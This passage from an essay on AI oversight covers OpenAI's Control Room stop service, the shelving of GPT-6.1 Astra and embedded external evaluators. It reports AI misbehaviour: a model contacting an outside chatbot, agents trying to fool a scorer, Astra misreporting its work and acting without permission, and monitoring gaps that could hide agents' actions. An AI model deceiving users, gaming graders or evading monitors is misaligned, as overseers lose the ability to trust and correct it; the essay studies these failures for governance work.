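OpenAI has built part of this scheme into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room that gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which blocks the request if somebody has stopped the job. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

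A job halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The delay exists because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room breaks down or is attacked, it blocks every request until it works again. This already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI described the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. A monitoring model can also trigger a stop. OpenAI says this monitor detected the September incident, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

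The July attack took hours to develop, so a 35-second delay would have been short enough if somebody had ordered a stop. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but that would not have helped in June, when staff looked at an alert and misjudged it. The monitor can stop a job itself, which offers more protection against this mistake if it detects the danger and staff do not simply restart the job.

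The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before employees begin using a research model and another before its release to customers. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps frontier models off the live internet. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once people use the model for ordinary work.

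The reviewers named in the guidelines all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but it does not promise that they always will. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the safety teams were to report to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. This may bring safety staff into decisions earlier, as OpenAI's chief research officer intended, but it also makes one executive responsible both for rapid progress and for the safety work that might justify slowing it.

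### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without permission, using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

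OpenAI made its decision by applying its release standard to the results of its tests of the model. Without the tests, it might have released the model as a routine upgrade. Even with the results, managers who had no standard to follow could have released it anyway, as they did in 2025 when expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

It is not publicly clear how much worse the new model was, whether it fell below a limit OpenAI had set in advance, or whether anyone used a veto. The decision became public in the same week as the guidelines on safety cases, so it is poor evidence that the new scheme works. Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

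His explanation matters because a model that misleads its own customers is a bad product. OpenAI would have faced a harder choice if customers had loved the model and the harm had fallen on other people, as in Krueger's argument about externalities. Mowshowitz thought the decision still had a downside for OpenAI, because it left Anthropic in a strong position with its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5.

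OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but repeated attempts make a test less reliable. Suppose a test wrongly passes a deceptive model 5% of the time. If OpenAI tried 20 deceptive versions, and the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

Training can also teach a model to do well on a test without making it more honest. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its intentions. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and halting progress if the rate exceeds a set limit. These precautions are useful, but the company would still choose the tests and the limit. Tests that the training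 team has never seen would provide better evidence, especially if outsiders wrote them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators access to OpenAI similar to an employee's, matching a pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI had already tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The researchers found a flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

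OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR in October. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff get office space, hardware and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which it considers too likely to leak. The exception has a commercial reason, but it could also hide a safety problem. The same article reports that researchers at OpenAI had warned about new designs that might make models harder to understand or control.

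OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | A team of six has four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
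| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and cannot publish results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have much less access than an employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the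 relationships over time.

The restriction on conversations could matter more than the limits on computer access, because an assessor who studied only the model would miss a breakdown in communication between staff and managers like the one before the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

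Apollo's terms show how much an outsider can still achieve. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### When the developer chooses its auditor

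OpenAI chose all four organisations and agreed the scope with each. An assessor that hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its refusal may be a sign of independence, and the report does not show that its work will be biased, but readers will reasonably trust its findings more if somebody else confirms them.

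Letting developers choose their auditors can distort results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and a developer can hear their provisional opinions before hiring one. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will miss the fault, and the developer can hire that one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring developers to publish every opinion they obtain.

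Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and because the law requires them, they go ahead even if a company loses interest. Their value will depend on who picks the auditor, whether the auditor can see training records and speak to staff freely, and what the company must do after a bad result. Companies may release several models between annual audits, so continuous monitoring would still matter.

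Other laws have already made some company practices mandatory. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. It could drop those without breaking these laws, much as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

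METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. This freedom is useful when a test turns out to be bad, but a company can also use it to weaken a standard that has become expensive to meet.

A published promise still has some force, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Altman's critics could do this in November because he had promised access like an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the new assessments to its commitments under September's White House accord, which is also voluntary. In the same week, California sued OpenAI. A court can order the company to act, whereas critics can only embarrass it. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

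Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Shared standards would make it harder for one company to choose an easy test. But if the companies control the body, they could lower the standards for all of them.

### Rules that make good behaviour pay

Institutional rules can also apply to the AI agents themselves. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules under which agents that pursue their own goals produce the result people want. In its example, two selfish agents have to share a cake that a person wants divided equally. An agent that could cut the cake and choose first would take all of it. Requiring the agent that cuts to choose second makes equal halves its best option, without anyone having to retrain the agents.

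Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible. An agent must do at least as well by acting on its real objective, R, as by pretending to have any other objective, R′:

U(R) ≥ U(R′) for every R′

Here U is the agent's pay-off, judged by its real objective, when the other agents act on theirs. Suppose AI agents bid for an hour on a powerful computer, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the hour is worth $10 to an agent and its rival bids $7, the agent wins by bidding $10, pays $7 and gains $3. If it bid $6, it would lose the auction and miss that gain. If the rival had bid $11, the agent could win by bidding $12, but it would lose $1. The agent can never do better than by bidding the hour's true value to it, so the auctioneer learns that value without looking inside the agent.

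Zhang and colleagues also suggest using contracts that reward an agent for doing what a person wants, and choosing carefully what information to give it. Their position paper offers early ideas about how to apply these tools. A rule that makes each agent honest on its own may not work against agents that cooperate. In the auction, for example, if the rival agent agrees to bid nothing, the winner pays nothing and the two can share the savings.

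Pierucci and colleagues address this problem with what they call a governance graph, a map kept separate from the agents that sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and others enforce the rules with rewards and penalties. This is meant to make obeying the rules the choice that benefits each agent most, regardless of its training.

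In the earlier petrol station example, each owner earns $500 more a day when both stations charge the high price. A fine would remove the advantage if

q × F > $500

where q is the daily chance of catching the agents and F is the fine. If an inspector has a 10% chance of catching them, the fine must be more than $5,000. If the agents learn to disguise their cooperation and the chance falls to 1%, it must be more than $50,000.

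A companion paper applies the framework to collusion in a simulated market, where AI agents decide how much to sell and the total supply sets the price. A simulation can show whether penalties discourage collusion among particular models. It is less informative about real markets, where the designers do not control what agents can see or do, and where an honest response to rising costs may look like collusion.

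Penalties also work only if they bear on the agent's goals, and Pierucci and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they always will. They describe an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. A regulator who misjudges an agent's goal, as the developers did here, may impose penalties that do not affect its choices.

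The July attack points to a more serious weakness, because OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer that they expected to catch them. Stronger penalties might have given them more reason to fool it. Rules of this kind therefore need records that agents cannot alter and technical research into what the agents are trying to do.

### A research agenda for both sides

In 2023, researchers at a workshop in Berkeley and two other venues discussed how to combine these approaches. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, came out of those discussions and makes 15 proposals in three areas. The version later posted online is dated January 2025.

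The area on AI governance includes support for whistleblowers. Employees may know about a serious danger even when no law has been broken, so Curtis and colleagues suggest protecting a wider range of disclosures, setting up a legal defence fund and providing advisers on security and the press. The proposal became more relevant in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been in contact with an outside researcher. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

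Outsiders do not know what information was involved, so they cannot tell whether broader legal protection would or should have covered the dismissed employees. But the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to embedded evaluators, who depend on staff to point out what is missing from the records.

To help understand AI systems, Curtis and colleagues propose directly testing the reward models used in RLHF. Outsiders can look for faults in a public chatbot by talking to it, but they cannot query a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train other systems. Testers could give the reward model strange or harmful text and check whether the text scores highly. Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar aim. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and will have access to some of the training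 data.

For the area on AI's social impacts, the agenda proposes regular surveys of how AI affects the people who use it. A centre at the University of Southern California had already begun such surveys. They found that the share of Americans who said they had used a language model rose from about 10% in spring 2023 to 18% that autumn, and that few reported harm. Later studies have measured particular effects, such as the spread of AI-written text in medical abstracts. Surveys repeated for years could detect slow changes that tests before release would miss, although people may not recognise some kinds of harm, such as an assistant that always agrees with them.

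Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that did not involve new research, including creating public institutions and changing how companies are run. That was reasonable for a research agenda, but it means the agenda can suggest how to test a deliberative assembly or an auditor without creating an organisation that is required to take account of either. They recognise this danger for public deliberation, warning against "democracy washing" and saying that such processes need real power over decisions about AI.
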